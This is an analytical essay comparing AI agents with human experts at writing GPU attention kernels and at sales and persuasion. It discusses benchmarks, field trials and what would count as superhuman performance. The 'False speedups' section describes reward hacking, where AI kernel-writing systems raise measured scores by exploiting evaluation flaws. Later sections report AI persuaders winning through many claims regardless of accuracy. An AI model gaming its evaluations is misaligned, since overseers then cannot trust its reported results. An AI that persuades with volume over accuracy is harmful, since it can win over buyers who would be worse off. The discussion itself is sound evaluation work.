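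The comparison doesn't show that Claude is better than the best people, although Anthropic calls the result superhuman. The human figure of four is for one skilled researcher working for a single day. Contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun made their starting program 15 times as fast in nine months, so people can far exceed a factor of four on this sort of work given more time. The factor of 52 also depends on how slow the starting code was, and Anthropic warns against focusing on the multiple or treating it as a speedup of real training. The increase from three to 52 is more informative because both models were measured on the same test.

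### Attention kernels written by agents

FlashAttention-4 and cuDNN, NVIDIA's closed-source library, are much stronger baselines, because specialists spent months tuning both for the B200. *AVO* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at NVIDIA that worked on attention for seven days without human intervention. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and could read the chip's documentation and FlashAttention-4's source code. It decided which program to modify and when to test it, whereas in AlphaEvolve a fixed procedure makes those decisions. A supervising program suggested new directions when the agent got stuck. The agent explored more than 500 ideas and kept 40 successive versions.

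With masking, which lets each token draw only on earlier ones, the final kernel was 0.4% to 3.5% faster than cuDNN and 5.0% to 10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4. Without masking, it was about 2% faster than cuDNN on long inputs, and the difference on short inputs was within measurement noise.

In one improvement, the agent changed how its FlashAttention kernel handles rescaling. An early version checked whether rescaling was necessary and skipped it if not. The check made groups of threads wait for one another, which took more time than the check saved. The agent replaced it with code that always calculates a scaling factor and uses 1 when no rescaling is needed. This made the kernel faster than the agent's previous version, by 8.1% without masking and 1.6% with it. A specialist might make this sort of change, which depends on knowing how the chip synchronises its threads.

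The comparison covers only the forward pass, one number format and four input lengths. The agent optimised its kernel on the same cases that Chen and colleagues later used to compare it with the libraries, so some of the advantage may not carry over to other inputs. They also tested grouped-query attention, a variant in which several heads share part of their data. The agent adapted its kernel to this variant in about 30 minutes, and the result was up to 7.0% faster than cuDNN, which is some evidence that the improvements were not specific to the original cases.

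The agent's kernel reached at most 1,668 trillion operations per second, or 74% of the B200's peak, compared with the 71% reported for FlashAttention-4 and the 79% that Stashuk and colleagues measured for their kernel. On FlashAttention-4's test cases, the Stashuk kernel was an average of 13.0% faster than FlashAttention-4 in the forward pass without masking but 1.5% slower with masking. Nobody has published a direct comparison between the Stashuk kernel and the agent's. A lead over FlashAttention-4 in March 2026 is no longer a lead over the best available kernel for every input.

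Oliaro, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Don't Equip*, tested a much wider range of inputs. Their agent, KernelSeek, wrote attention kernels for two generations of NVIDIA chips without using any of NVIDIA's libraries. On the B200, its kernels ran on average 1.46 times as fast as FlashAttention-4 across the 124 test cases that both could handle. But cuDNN was the fastest existing option in 92 of those cases. Compared with the fastest existing option for each case, the average advantage was only 7%:

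| Test cases on the B200 | Number | Speed relative to FlashAttention-4 | Speed relative to the fastest existing kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention's own tests | 33 | 1.44x | 1.09x |
| Edge cases | 28 | 2.02x | 1.42x |
| Input sizes typical of published papers | 55 | 1.30x | 0.92x |
| Production inputs | 8 | 1.10x | 1.02x |
| All | 124 | 1.46x | 1.07x |

The 7% advantage comes entirely from the edge cases. Without them, the average would be about 0.98, slightly slower than the fastest existing kernels. Oliaro and colleagues point out that the edge cases are short computations, so part of the gain comes from spending less time launching the kernel. That saves users time, but it doesn't show that the kernel itself is better. KernelSeek matched or beat the fastest existing kernel in 63 of the 124 cases. Most of the 1.46 therefore comes from cases where FlashAttention-4 was already slower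 than cuDNN.

A person with experience in computer systems also helped. They wrote no kernel code but sent 162 messages during the project, many of them questions about measurements or claimed limits. At one point, the agent's kernel needed fewer cycles than FlashAttention-4, but the whole computation was still slower. When asked where the time was going, the agent measured the entire call and found that unnecessary data copying outside the kernel accounted for the difference.

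Before building KernelSeek, the team had built an agent with more tools and no human steering. It stalled at half the speed of FlashAttention-3. The model worked for about 62 hours but made all its progress in the first 35 of 133 steps. KernelSeek, with 40 human messages, reached 1.13 times the speed of FlashAttention-3 on the same 26 cases. Each agent had only one run, and KernelSeek had already spent two days on a related kernel, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the human's questions. Chen and colleagues' agent also had no human steering, yet it beat FlashAttention-4. So steering isn't always necessary, but an agent without it can waste days on a design that has stopped improving.

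### How much room the agents leave

A comparison with experts doesn't show how much faster a kernel could become, because the experts' kernels may also be far from the hardware limit. In NVIDIA's SOL-ExecBench benchmark, the agents' solutions had a median speed-of-light (SOL) score of 0.732, where 0.5 is the speed of the original PyTorch code. The scoring formula implies that the median solution closed about 63% of the gap between PyTorch and the speed-of-light bound.

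If the PyTorch code takes three times as long as the bound, a solution with the median score still takes 1.7 times as long as the bound; if the PyTorch code takes ten times as long, the solution takes 4.3 times as long. The median score was lowest for single operations (0.688) and highest for kernels from systems that run trained models (0.789).

Lin and colleagues restricted the agents to PyTorch and standard Python packages and gave them a fixed budget of time and money, so agents with looser limits might do better. The score compares the agents' code with PyTorch code and the hardware, not with human experts. Where the agents' solutions beat PyTorch, they have since become the benchmark's baseline, so a later kernel that scores 0.5 on one of those problems is as fast as the agents' best.

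KernelBench, an older and widely used benchmark, counts how many of a model's kernels are correct and beat PyTorch by a chosen factor. Lin and colleagues note that many of its larger problems come from outdated AI models, and that a kernel can beat PyTorch without using a new chip's features. A harder variant instead measures performance as a share of the hardware limit, and a third-party table lists the best model at 23.5%. A kernel at that level could still run up to 4.3 times as fast. This second-hand figure deserves less weight than the SOL-ExecBench results, but both suggest that agents usually leave much more room for improvement than the attention result of 74% of peak would imply. That result took a week of work on one kernel, with the specialists' source code available.

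### False speedups

In February 2025, Sakana AI announced that its AI CUDA Engineer could make common operations 10 to 100 times as fast as in PyTorch. Within days, outside users found that some of the kernels were not faster. The company acknowledged that its system had exploited a flaw in the evaluation and withdrew the claim.

This is reward hacking, which means raising a measured score without doing the task the score was meant to measure. A search that tries thousands of programs is especially prone to it because it keeps whatever scores best. If one candidate in a thousand gets a high score through a flaw in the test, the search will probably find that candidate and build on it, even without any intention to cheat. Timing mistakes also produce false speedups. So do tests with too few inputs, because they can pass a kernel that gives wrong answers on other inputs.

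Lin and colleagues rejected 589 agent submissions, 14.5% of the total, for reward hacking. They ran automatic checks, had a language model review the code, and had people inspect every kernel that was due to become a new baseline. They had also removed problems whose wording allowed a high score without a faster kernel. The 14.5% doesn't include any false speedups that these checks missed. Given that rate, results from a test without such checks probably deserve little trust, especially when the reported speedup is large.

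The hardware limit also helps catch false speedups. If someone claims to have made FlashAttention-4 more than 1.4 times as fast on long inputs, for example, either the measurement is wrong or the task has changed. This check misses smaller false speedups, as well as most false speedups over slow PyTorch code, which runs far below the hardware limit. For those, the best test is to put the kernel into a complete application, compare the output with the original on real data, and measure the total time. According to Oliaro and colleagues, the speedups of kernels tested on only a few input shapes tend to shrink in production.

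### What would count as superhuman

An AI system would be superhuman at writing GPU kernels if it reliably wrote better ones than the best specialists can with their usual tools and time. None of these results shows that. Beating specialists by a few percent on one kernel isn't enough, because most of a specialist's value lies in handling many kernels, inputs and chips.

To count as superhuman, an agent's kernels would have to beat the vendors' libraries on input shapes the agent had not seen during its search. An organiser could draw several hundred shapes from production records after the agent has submitted its kernels, and compare each result with the fastest existing library for that shape. A reasonable threshold would be to beat that library on at least nine shapes in ten, without being much slower on the rest. KernelSeek matched or beat the fastest existing kernel in about half of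 its B200 cases, and some of those resembled the cases it had worked on. A company could already benefit by using the agent's kernels for the shapes where they are faster and cuDNN for the others, but the combined library's speed would not show that the agent had overtaken human engineers.

A superhuman system would also have to tune code for a new chip in days. Oliaro and colleagues say that expert teams still need months to produce the best kernels for each new generation of chips. NVIDIA's agent needed only a week, but it could read FlashAttention-4, in which specialists had already solved many of the B200's problems. A fair test would give an agent the documentation for an unreleased chip and kernels for older chips, then count the days until it matched what specialists eventually achieved. Hume's puzzles suggest that the models he tested were particularly weak at using unfamiliar instructions.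 But a new chip from an established company is less strange than his puzzles, and newer models may handle both better.

Neglected kernels offer the largest gains. Chen and colleagues' agent also wrote a kernel for Gated DeltaNet, an alternative to standard attention, that was up to 4.1 times as fast as the one in an established open-source library. After 24 hours of search each, three other kernels were between 1.1 and 1.6 times as fast as the expert-written versions. Even famous kernels have neglected uses. *Benchmarking Attention for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) found that FlashAttention-4 is generally slower than cuDNN on some of the shapes that occur in models for tabular data, and used eight agents to try to improve it.

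Gains on neglected kernels are useful but don't clearly demonstrate skill, because specialists may never have spent much time on the code. To control for this, an organiser could choose 50 neglected kernels at random and pay specialists to spend a week on each, while agents worked on the same kernels. If the agents' kernels were consistently closer to the speed-of-light bound than the specialists', that would show greater skill. If the results were equal but the agents cost a hundredth as much, companies would still have good reason to use them on hundreds of kernels that nobody tunes today.

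Finally, engineers would have to merge the kernels into widely used software and keep them there. This tests what a benchmark leaves out, such as whether a kernel handles rare inputs and whether someone can repair it when the surrounding software changes. KernelSeek's code for the B200 is 10,200 lines long, and one of its fast paths works only if certain blocks of data are adjacent in memory. Hume says performance engineers at Anthropic now spend much of their time on difficult debugging, system design, checking that systems work correctly and simplifying Claude's code. An agent that produced fast kernels but left all of that work to people would have automated only part of the specialist's job.

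A good measure of agent-written kernels would be the share still in use a year after engineers merged them, compared with the share for kernels written by specialists. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that a scheduling rule from AlphaEvolve had been in use in its data centres for more than a year and recovered 0.7% of the company's computing capacity on average. That rule was not a kernel, and it was probably easier for engineers to trust and maintain because it was short and readable.

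## Sales: what limits a seller, and how far the best fall short

No data sheet gives the highest rate at which anyone could sell, so the headroom in sales depends on an estimated ceiling. A seller's job is to turn leads, who are potential customers usually passed on by the company, into buyers. The conversion rate is the share of leads who buy. Companies keep detailed sales records, but a seller's total combines several quantities, only some of which reflect skill.

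### The parts of a sales result

The revenue that a seller brings in over a month is

contacts × conversion rate × price per sale × share of sales kept.

The last factor removes sales that customers later cancel. If a seller speaks to 500 leads, 5% of them buy at $200, and 80% of those buyers keep the product, the company ends up with $4,000. A seller who chooses leads who are likely to need the product will have a higher conversion rate and fewer cancellations.

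| Part | What effort adds | What skill adds | What the product and employer decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contacts | Longer hours, persistence | A well-organised day | Supply of leads, calling software |
| Choice of leads | Time spent on research | Judging who needs the product | Territory, customer data |
| Conversion rate | Follow-up calls | Asking about needs, answering doubts | Quality and price compared with rivals |
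| Price per sale | Very little | Negotiating, combining products | Price list, discount rules |
| Sales kept | Calls after the sale | Matching the product to the customer | Whether the product works, cancellation terms |

Sellers can differ greatly in results without differing greatly in any one ability. A seller who is 20% better than average on each of the four factors in the formula brings in about twice the average revenue, because 1.2⁴ is 2.07. However, improving one factor can worsen another. More contacts leave less time for each, a discount raises the conversion rate but lowers the price, and pressure wins sales that customers cancel a week later. Multiplying the best figures anyone has achieved on each factor would therefore overestimate the ceiling.

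The most obvious human limit is on the number of contacts, since a person can hold only one telephone conversation at a time. Software that held thousands at once could sell far more than any person without being better at selling. That advantage would run out once the company had contacted everyone in its market. Sales per lead is therefore a better measure of skill than sales per seller.

### A ceiling on useful sales

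One reasonable ceiling is that everyone who would be better off with the product buys it, and nobody else does. "Better off" means compared with the customer's next-best option, which might be a rival product or keeping the money. This ceiling assumes a fixed price, because more people benefit from a product at $100 than at $200.

Suppose a company gives each seller 1,000 similar leads. An average seller closes 50 sales and the best seller closes 120. If 400 of the leads would benefit from the product, a perfect seller would make 400 sales, 3.3 times as many as the best seller. If only 150 would benefit, a perfect seller would make 150 sales, 1.25 times as many as the best seller. The sales records could be identical in both cases, so even with perfect records, the company can't calculate the headroom without finding out how many of its leads would benefit.

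One way to do this is to offer a free trial to a random sample of leads and count how many choose to pay the full price afterwards. If 60 out of 200 do, about 30% of leads would benefit, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 24% to 36%. The ceiling would then be between 240 and 360 sales, or two to three times the best seller's result. The estimate could be too high if people keep paying out of inertia, or too low if the benefits take longer than the trial to appear. Interviewing the leads a year later would help correct both errors.

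The estimate also has to allow for the best seller's mistakes. If 30 of the 120 buyers would have been better off without the product, only 90 of the sales were useful. The headroom is then 4.4 times if 400 leads would benefit and 1.7 times if 150 would. Unreachable leads reduce the headroom. If 100 of the 400 never answer the phone, a seller who depends on the phone can make at most 300 useful sales.

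Some leads would have bought the product without talking to a seller. If that is true of 20 of the 1,000 leads, the average seller adds 30 sales and the best adds 100. The best seller is then 3.3 times as good as the average one, instead of 2.4 times. As with the *TasteVal* scores, the ratio depends on where zero is set.

A different ceiling is the largest number of people any seller could get to buy, including those who would be worse off for buying. This could be close to all 1,000 leads, or about 8.3 times the best seller's result. It measures power over customers, so a successful lie counts as much as a good explanation. Someone studying fraud or manipulation needs this measure, but it would badly mislead someone estimating how much customers could gain from better selling. Excluding cancelled sales removes only some of the sales that leave customers worse off, because people often keep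 paying for things they don't use.

### How much sellers differ

Results vary more from person to person in sales than in most other work. *Individual Differences in Output Variability as a Function of Job Complexity* (Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch, 1990) measured the spread in workers' output as the standard deviation divided by the mean. In non-sales jobs, the spread was about 19% for simple work, 32% for moderately complex work and 48% for highly complex work. It was considerably larger in sales jobs.

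The best people may also be further ahead than a standard deviation suggests. In *The Best and the Rest*, O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012) compared how well a bell curve and a power law fit 198 sets of performance data. The power law, in which a few people can produce a large share of the total, was the better fit for 186 of them. Among academic researchers, for example, the top 5% produced 26% of the articles counted.

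This is only indirect evidence about sales, because the data covered researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes. For sales, O'Boyle and Aguinis cite a 1974 argument that a small group of skilled people dominates the selling of cars, insurance and stocks. They also say that when one employee accounts for a disproportionate share of a company's sales, the usual advice to analysts is to drop that person from the data or adjust the figure to something more "reasonable". This would hide such a group, so anyone using published data to find the best human seller should check that the top sellers' figures haven't been dropped or adjusted.

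Later work found a less extreme distribution. In *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal*, Joo, Aguinis and Bradley compared seven distributions on 229 datasets, including some from call centres and bank tellers. They concluded that in 75% of the datasets the number of high performers probably falls off exponentially, which is faster than under a pure power law. In an exponential distribution, the top 10% of people produce 33% of the total, according to Daniel and Todd's review, *How much does performance differ between people?*, compared with 99.5% in a power law that Joo and colleagues use as an illustration. Daniel and Todd doubt the statistical methods behind some of these studies, and suggest asking what share of the total top performers produce instead of debating what to call the distribution.

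The spread also depends on how many opportunities people get. O'Boyle and Aguinis found that 71% of NBA basketball players scored fewer points than the mean, because a few players scored so many. But Daniel and Todd list points per minute on court among the measures without an unusually long tail of high performers. Better players get more minutes and longer careers, so their totals exaggerate the differences in scoring ability. Sales totals exaggerate differences in selling ability in the same way when a manager gives the best leads to the best sellers.

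Territory can matter more than skill. Suppose the richness of sellers' territories has a standard deviation of 40%, their skill has a standard deviation of 30%, and the two are independent. Total sales then have a standard deviation of roughly 50% (the square root of 0.4² + 0.3²), and skill accounts for only 36% of the variance. Averaging sales over several years doesn't remove the effect of territory, because a rich territory stays rich. The company can separate the two effects by moving sellers between territories or by distributing leads at random.

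### How much of the gap is knowledge

Sandvik, Saouma and colleagues (2020), in *Workplace Knowledge Flows*, studied a company whose agents sell television, telephone and internet services to people who call in. A computer sends each call to a random available agent in the relevant division, so agents can't choose their leads. Revenue per call depends on how many callers buy and what they buy.

Even under these conditions, an agent at the 75th percentile brought in about 48% more revenue per call than one at the 25th, after Sandvik and colleagues adjusted for chance variation. The gap was just as wide among agents with above-median experience. If the logarithm of revenue per call follows a bell curve, the best of the roughly 650 agents in the two offices studied would bring in about two and a half times as much per call as the median agent. This is only a rough estimate, because it extrapolates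 from the middle half of the agents to the very top.

About a third of agents in a survey said top sellers succeed because they know how to find out what a caller needs. Most of the others were evenly split between those who credited a better sales process, such as knowing when to suggest a product, and those who credited better knowledge of the products.

Sandvik and colleagues then ran an experiment to test whether agents could pass this knowledge on. They divided 653 agents into four groups and paired them up for four weeks, with half of the agents changing partners each week. In the first group, partners filled in worksheets about their difficult calls and asked each other for advice. In the second, pairs competed for prizes worth about $50 by raising their joint revenue per call. The third group did both, and the fourth did neither.

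The meetings raised revenue per call by 24%, and the prizes alone raised it by 13%. Twenty weeks after the experiment ended, agents who had held meetings were still selling 18% to 21% more than the control groups, whether or not they had also competed for prizes. The effect of the prizes alone had disappeared. Extra effort would probably have faded too, so the lasting gain is good evidence that the agents had learned something. In the journal version, Saouma, Stanton and colleagues describe the average gain from the meetings only as more than 15%, so the 24% figure deserves less weight than the persistence of the effect.

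A lasting gain of 20% is nearly half the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles, since two such gains compound to 44%. Much of the difference between ordinary and good sellers in this company therefore seems to come from knowledge that one agent can pass to another in a few short meetings. Most of the worksheets contained specific advice, such as how to present a bundle of products, what to do when a customer has trouble with a credit check, or when to offer a discount.

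Weak sellers with strong partners gained the most. But agents with above-median sales also improved when they had strong partners, so even good sellers had not learned everything their colleagues knew. A seller who combined the useful techniques of all 650 agents would probably outperform every one of them. The experiment can't show by how much, or how much further a seller could improve with techniques that nobody in the company had discovered.

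It also measured the company's revenue, not the benefit to customers. Agents earn commission on revenue, and part of their job is to sell premium packages, so some of the extra revenue may have come from callers who bought more than they needed. That revenue would not count as progress towards a ceiling based on useful sales.

### Does persuasion have a low ceiling?

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, an AI safety researcher, doubts that superhuman persuasion is possible. He accepts that selling takes some skill, but argues that above a fairly low level of skill, success depends mostly on finding the right audience and making many attempts. He says hypnosis works mainly on people who want it to work. He also sees no definite examples of extraordinary political talent, because famous politicians rose to power only once or twice, and being in the right place at the right time can explain that as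 well as talent.

He also has a more general reason for doubt. The domains where a few people dominate everybody else, such as chess and mathematics, tend to have clear rules, objective measures of success and little noise. Persuasion has none of these, and its targets adapt and resist.

The call-centre results are evidence against the strongest form of the "low bar" claim. The company supplied the callers and assigned them to agents at random, yet revenue per call still differed widely between agents. The results are compatible with the narrower claim that extraordinary persuasion is rare, because agents mostly attributed success to understanding customers' needs and knowing the products and the sales process. For example, an agent who knows which internet package is available at the caller's address can sell it without unusual charm.

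Even if Gietelink Oldenziel is right about what limits sellers, there may still be a lot of headroom in sales. Finding the right audience is itself a skill, and people do it with limited time and information. Suppose the company in the invented example has 10,000 possible leads and time to call only 1,000. If 15% of the leads would benefit, a seller who calls at random reaches about 150 of them, while one who could identify those people in advance could spend all 1,000 calls on them. The second seller could make several times as many sales with the same ability to persuade. Gietelink Oldenziel's argument therefore limits the headroom in conversation much more than in the whole job.

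The role of noise is also less clear than the argument suggests. Luck affects every hand of poker, yet the near-perfect strategy for limit hold'em reliably beats ordinary players in the long run. Noise does make a skill harder to learn. Suppose a new opening line raises a seller's conversion rate from 5% to 6%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the 5% significance level, a test needs about 8,000 calls with each version. The agents in Sandvik and colleagues' study took about 62 calls a week, so one agent alone would need about five years. All 650 agents together would need about half a week. Individual sellers have probably missed many improvements of this size, which a company or a machine could find by pooling everyone's calls.

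The replies to Gietelink Oldenziel mostly concern personal data and tailoring. A politician giving a speech has to say the same thing to everyone, which limits how well the speech can suit any one listener. A machine could read what each person has written and talk to each of them privately about what they already believe and care about. Some people are also clearly more charismatic than others, which suggests there is skill to be gained. Another reply is that people's preferences are inconsistent, so a persuader who understands the inconsistencies can exploit them.

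These replies are plausible, but they don't establish how large the effect would be. Good sellers already tailor what they say by asking questions, so the relevant comparison is between that tailoring and tailoring with more data. Knowing somebody well also doesn't guarantee persuading them, since most people find it hard to change the mind of a parent or spouse. And if a seller learns from the data that a lead has no use for the product, the useful response is to stop calling. Exploiting inconsistent preferences would increase sales, but mainly towards the higher ceiling that includes people who lose by buying. Experiments that vary how much personal information a persuader has can test the claim about tailoring directly.

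### Sales taken from rivals

A company gains a sale whether the customer is new to the market or would otherwise have bought from a competitor, but the market grows only when the customer is new. Suppose 1,000 households in a town would benefit from broadband, and two equally good providers have 300 customers each. The first provider finds a much better way of selling and signs up 200 more households, 150 of them from its rival. Its customer base grows by 67%, but the number of households with broadband grows by only 8%, from 600 to 650.

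If the second provider then adopts the same method, it may win its 150 customers back. Most of the headroom each provider has when it improves alone disappears when both improve. The lasting gain comes from households that had no broadband before. There are 400 of them at the start, so total useful sales can rise by at most two-thirds, however well both companies sell.

Persuading customers to switch can still be useful if the new product suits them better. A household that moves from a slow internet connection to a fast one at the same price is better off, and a ceiling based on customers' benefit should count that gain. If the two products are equally good, only the company benefits, and the customer may have to spend an afternoon waiting for the installer.

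Ordinary sales experiments can't separate these cases. A computer allocated calls to Sandvik and colleagues' agents, so they didn't take calls from one another, but we can't tell from revenue per call which callers would otherwise have signed up with a different company. A better experiment would randomly assign whole towns to the old or the new way of selling and record all providers' sales in each town. It would also need to run long enough to detect purchases that people merely made earlier. If a seller persuades 100 households to buy in March instead of June, March sales rise, but the total by the end of June is unchanged.

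## Sales: experiments with AI sellers and what would count as superhuman

In text conversations, AI systems now change people's minds more effectively than expert human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. The UK government's AI Security Institute supported the work. The evidence from actual selling is weaker, because the field experiments mostly used older systems, compared AI with having no seller, or came from a company with a product to sell.

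### Persuasion against experts

In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a partner for about 14 minutes, and then rated the proposal again. The partner was randomly either a human or an AI model such as Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, and people didn't know which they had. As a baseline, some people instead chatted with an AI model about a neutral topic.

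The human persuaders had strong reasons to do well. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four of them were world champions. They chose the proposals, were paid for about eight hours of research, and earned a larger bonus on each conversation the better they did relative to the AI. Another group was made up of the best performers in a tournament of 1,154 online workers. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm, had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers, and earned £140 an hour. In every group except the ordinary online workers, the best persuader won £1,000.

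| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best of the tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The 4.1 figure compares the coached debaters only with the AI models in the same experiment. The debaters trailed by 6.0 points before coaching, calculated the same way.

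The coaching lasted eight hours. Debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how much each of their conversations had changed the other person's view, and look up what the AI would have said at any point. They then wrote longer messages with more facts, but their results improved by only about one point, which could easily be chance.

No individual did better than the AI either. The highest estimate for any one person was 9.9 points, four below the AI's. Each estimate is adjusted towards the group average because most people had too few conversations for a precise score. Without that adjustment, three of the 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's, but chance alone would produce about 16. A rare brilliant persuader could still exist, but the data show no sign of one.

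These results also weigh against the argument that persuasion has a low ceiling. The elite debaters moved people only 3.6 points further than ordinary online workers did, but the AI models moved them another 4.6 points beyond that. The narrow human range reflected what people can do in a typed conversation, so the human results alone might have wrongly suggested that skill hardly matters beyond a basic level.

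### Where the advantage comes from

The AI models wrote much more in the same time. Debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds to write, while the AI models' messages averaged 294 words and arrived in less than a second. As a result, the AI models made about 37 factual claims per conversation.

Hackenburg and colleagues tested this explanation by limiting some of the AI models to human message lengths and delays. These models made about 12 claims per conversation, and their lead over the coached debaters disappeared (a difference of 0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). So the AI had won because it could say five times as much, not because it was better than a well-prepared expert at choosing what to say in 50 words.

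Customers give a seller limited time, so a seller who can answer more of their doubts in that time will probably make more sales per lead. Holding thousands of conversations at once would not raise that rate.

The advantage may be much smaller on the telephone. Reading a 294-word message aloud at 150 words a minute takes about two minutes, and a person can talk just as fast. The title of the November 2026 revision rightly limits the claim to text-based dialogue. Part of the speed gap also came from the experiments' rules, which barred human persuaders from pasting in text or typing while they waited for a reply. A professional at a company's chat desk can use prepared answers.

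Buyers would not necessarily be better informed. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion, and the number of accurate claims for only 75%. People's feeling that their partner had lied or made things up also had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of false claims in the conversation. A seller who persuades by making many claims can therefore win customers who would be better off not buying, as well as those who would benefit.

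In the fourth experiment, people received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers' firm, AppcoUK, had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence, so the AI's effect was more than three times as large. The difference of 14.7 pence is more reliable than the ratio, because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be anywhere between 1.5 and 11.6 pence. People also rated the AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers.

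Most of the effect on opinions faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. When people in the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus after about four and a half months, their earlier conversation no longer had a detectable effect on how much they gave. This fading matters less for a one-off sale, which can be completed before the buyer's enthusiasm fades, than for a subscription that customers can cancel at any time.

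### AI on the telephone

In sales, unlike in these experiments, the other person usually knows, or soon guesses, who is talking and what they want. In a 2019 field experiment, Xueming Luo and colleagues had AI callers offer borrowers an attractive loan renewal. When the callers did not mention that they were AI, they did as well as proficient human staff and four times as well as inexperienced staff. According to *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the success rate fell by 80% when the callers disclosed this at the start. Borrowers who heard the disclosure also rated the caller as less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

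That experiment predates the AI models most people now use every day, so the penalty may have shrunk. Hackenburg and colleagues point to more recent research in which labelling a message as AI-generated did not make it less persuasive. But reading a labelled message is different from taking a sales call from a machine, so whether the penalty has gone still needs to be tested on buyers.

Choi and colleagues studied a harder kind of persuasion, getting people to repay overdue debts. Each month, a Chinese consumer lender took a random tenth of newly overdue debts above 300 yuan (about $42) and gave half of them to AI callers for the first five days, after which humans took over. Humans handled the other half from the start. By the fifth day, the AI callers had collected 12 percentage points less of the overdue money than the humans had. The gap shrank to two points by the tenth day and 0.8 by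 the thirtieth, then hardly narrowed over the next 11 months.

The lender left most debts below 300 yuan with AI callers permanently. Choi and colleagues compared debts just below that threshold with debts just above it and found a gap that peaked at nine points after about a month and was still around five after a year.

On the first call they answered, borrowers were 21 percentage points less likely to promise to repay if the caller was an AI, and those who promised an AI were less likely to keep their word. Choi and colleagues suggest that people feel less bound by a promise to a machine. If so, better conversation would close only part of the gap, because the rest depends on how people regard the caller. The gap may also have simpler causes, since the human callers made nearly one more call per day to each borrower, and the AI callers, which date from around 2021, had shorter conversations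 and probably handled complicated situations badly.

The system is old, so this is weak evidence about AI callers in 2026. The study's findings about what happened after the calls are more useful. Borrowers whom an AI had called first were one to two percentage points more likely to pay late in each of the next 12 months, so a company that looked only at the first month would have missed part of the harm. The lender did better with human callers even after subtracting their salaries, except on small debts, where humans and AI did about equally well. China's National Natural Science Foundation funded the research.

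### AI in online shops

The retail results are better for AI, but much of the gain comes from answering customers who previously got no answer. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports seven randomised experiments at a large cross-border shopping platform in 2023 and 2024. One experiment covered 44,614 customers who had asked a question before buying. The platform connected a random two-thirds to an AI chatbot and sent the rest an automatic message saying that no service was available. Sales per customer were 16.3% higher with the chatbot, at about $1.95 compared with $1.68.

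This 16.3% is the gain from offering customers help before a sale when they would otherwise have had none. The platform used its few human agents for complaints after the sale, so the chatbot did work that people could have done but weren't doing. In further tests, the chatbot's service was about as good as that of human agents. Customers who dealt with the chatbot and could move on to a human when necessary spent 11.5% more than customers who had only human agents. That comparison comes closer to measuring better selling, but the evidence is statistically weak (p < 0.1), and the higher spending came from AI and people working together.

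Two of the experiments compared AI with human writers. In one, products with AI-written titles in Google advertisements sold 4.5% less than products with the sellers' own titles, a difference that could be due to chance. In the other, staff had written about 2,000 different notifications for customers' phones, and the AI wrote nearly 2.7 million. The share of customers who bought something rose by 3.0%, from about 0.16%. Only about 40% of customers in the AI group received AI-written messages, so the effect on those who did may have been nearer 7.5%.

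The notifications roughly test whether tailoring would make a machine far more persuasive. Using more than a thousand times as many versions produced a small gain. But a notification is only a line or two long, and a machine that could ask questions first would have much more to tailor.

Fang and colleagues found no increase in returned products and no fall in customer ratings, so there is no sign that the extra sales came from pressure or false claims. But return rates can miss some dissatisfaction, because returning a parcel across a border is a nuisance. Public grants funded part of the research. One of the five authors worked for the platform during the project, and two others were its paid consultants.

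### A trial against working sales staff

*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports a much larger trial with newer models. From May to September 2026, the trial randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors on 100 websites to a site with no sales agent, with Javo (an AI model trained on 4.6 million commercial conversations), or with an agent running on the general-purpose model GPT-5.2. On 20 of the websites, some visitors got the site's own chat staff instead. Both AI agents introduced themselves as AI.

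Among visitors who started a chat during staffed hours, 11.26% of those who talked to Javo bought, booked or became a serious lead, compared with 11.20% of those who talked to staff. Customer satisfaction was also nearly the same, at 4.42 out of five for Javo and 4.43 for staff. A conversation cost six cents with Javo and $3.40 with a person.

Taken at face value, this result is a tie between the AI and ordinary sales staff, most of whom had spent about two years in the job. But if chat staff vary as much as the telephone agents in Sandvik and colleagues' study, the best of them sell more than twice as much per customer as an AI that matches the typical one.

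There are also good reasons to treat the trial with caution. Tannenbaum is the founder and chief executive of the company that sells Javo, and he reports no study registration or independent statistical review. Visitors who choose to chat with an AI may differ from those who choose to chat with a person, so random assignment doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. The plan counted Javo as equivalent if it fell up to 10% short of the staff, whereas the results section uses 7%. This change is harmless because the confidence interval reaches only 5% below the staff's result.

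The revenue figures are harder to reconcile. Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10.0% compared with no agent and by 16.9% compared with the GPT-5.2 agent, which implies that the GPT-5.2 agent made revenue about 6% lower than having no agent. Tannenbaum does not explain this. Visitors who chatted were 21.6% more likely to buy with Javo than with the GPT-5.2 agent, but only 8% of visitors chatted. For this to raise total revenue by 16.9%, that 8% would have to bring in about 78% of all revenue, unless Javo's buyers also placed much larger orders. Until someone independent repeats the trial, its design is more useful than its results.

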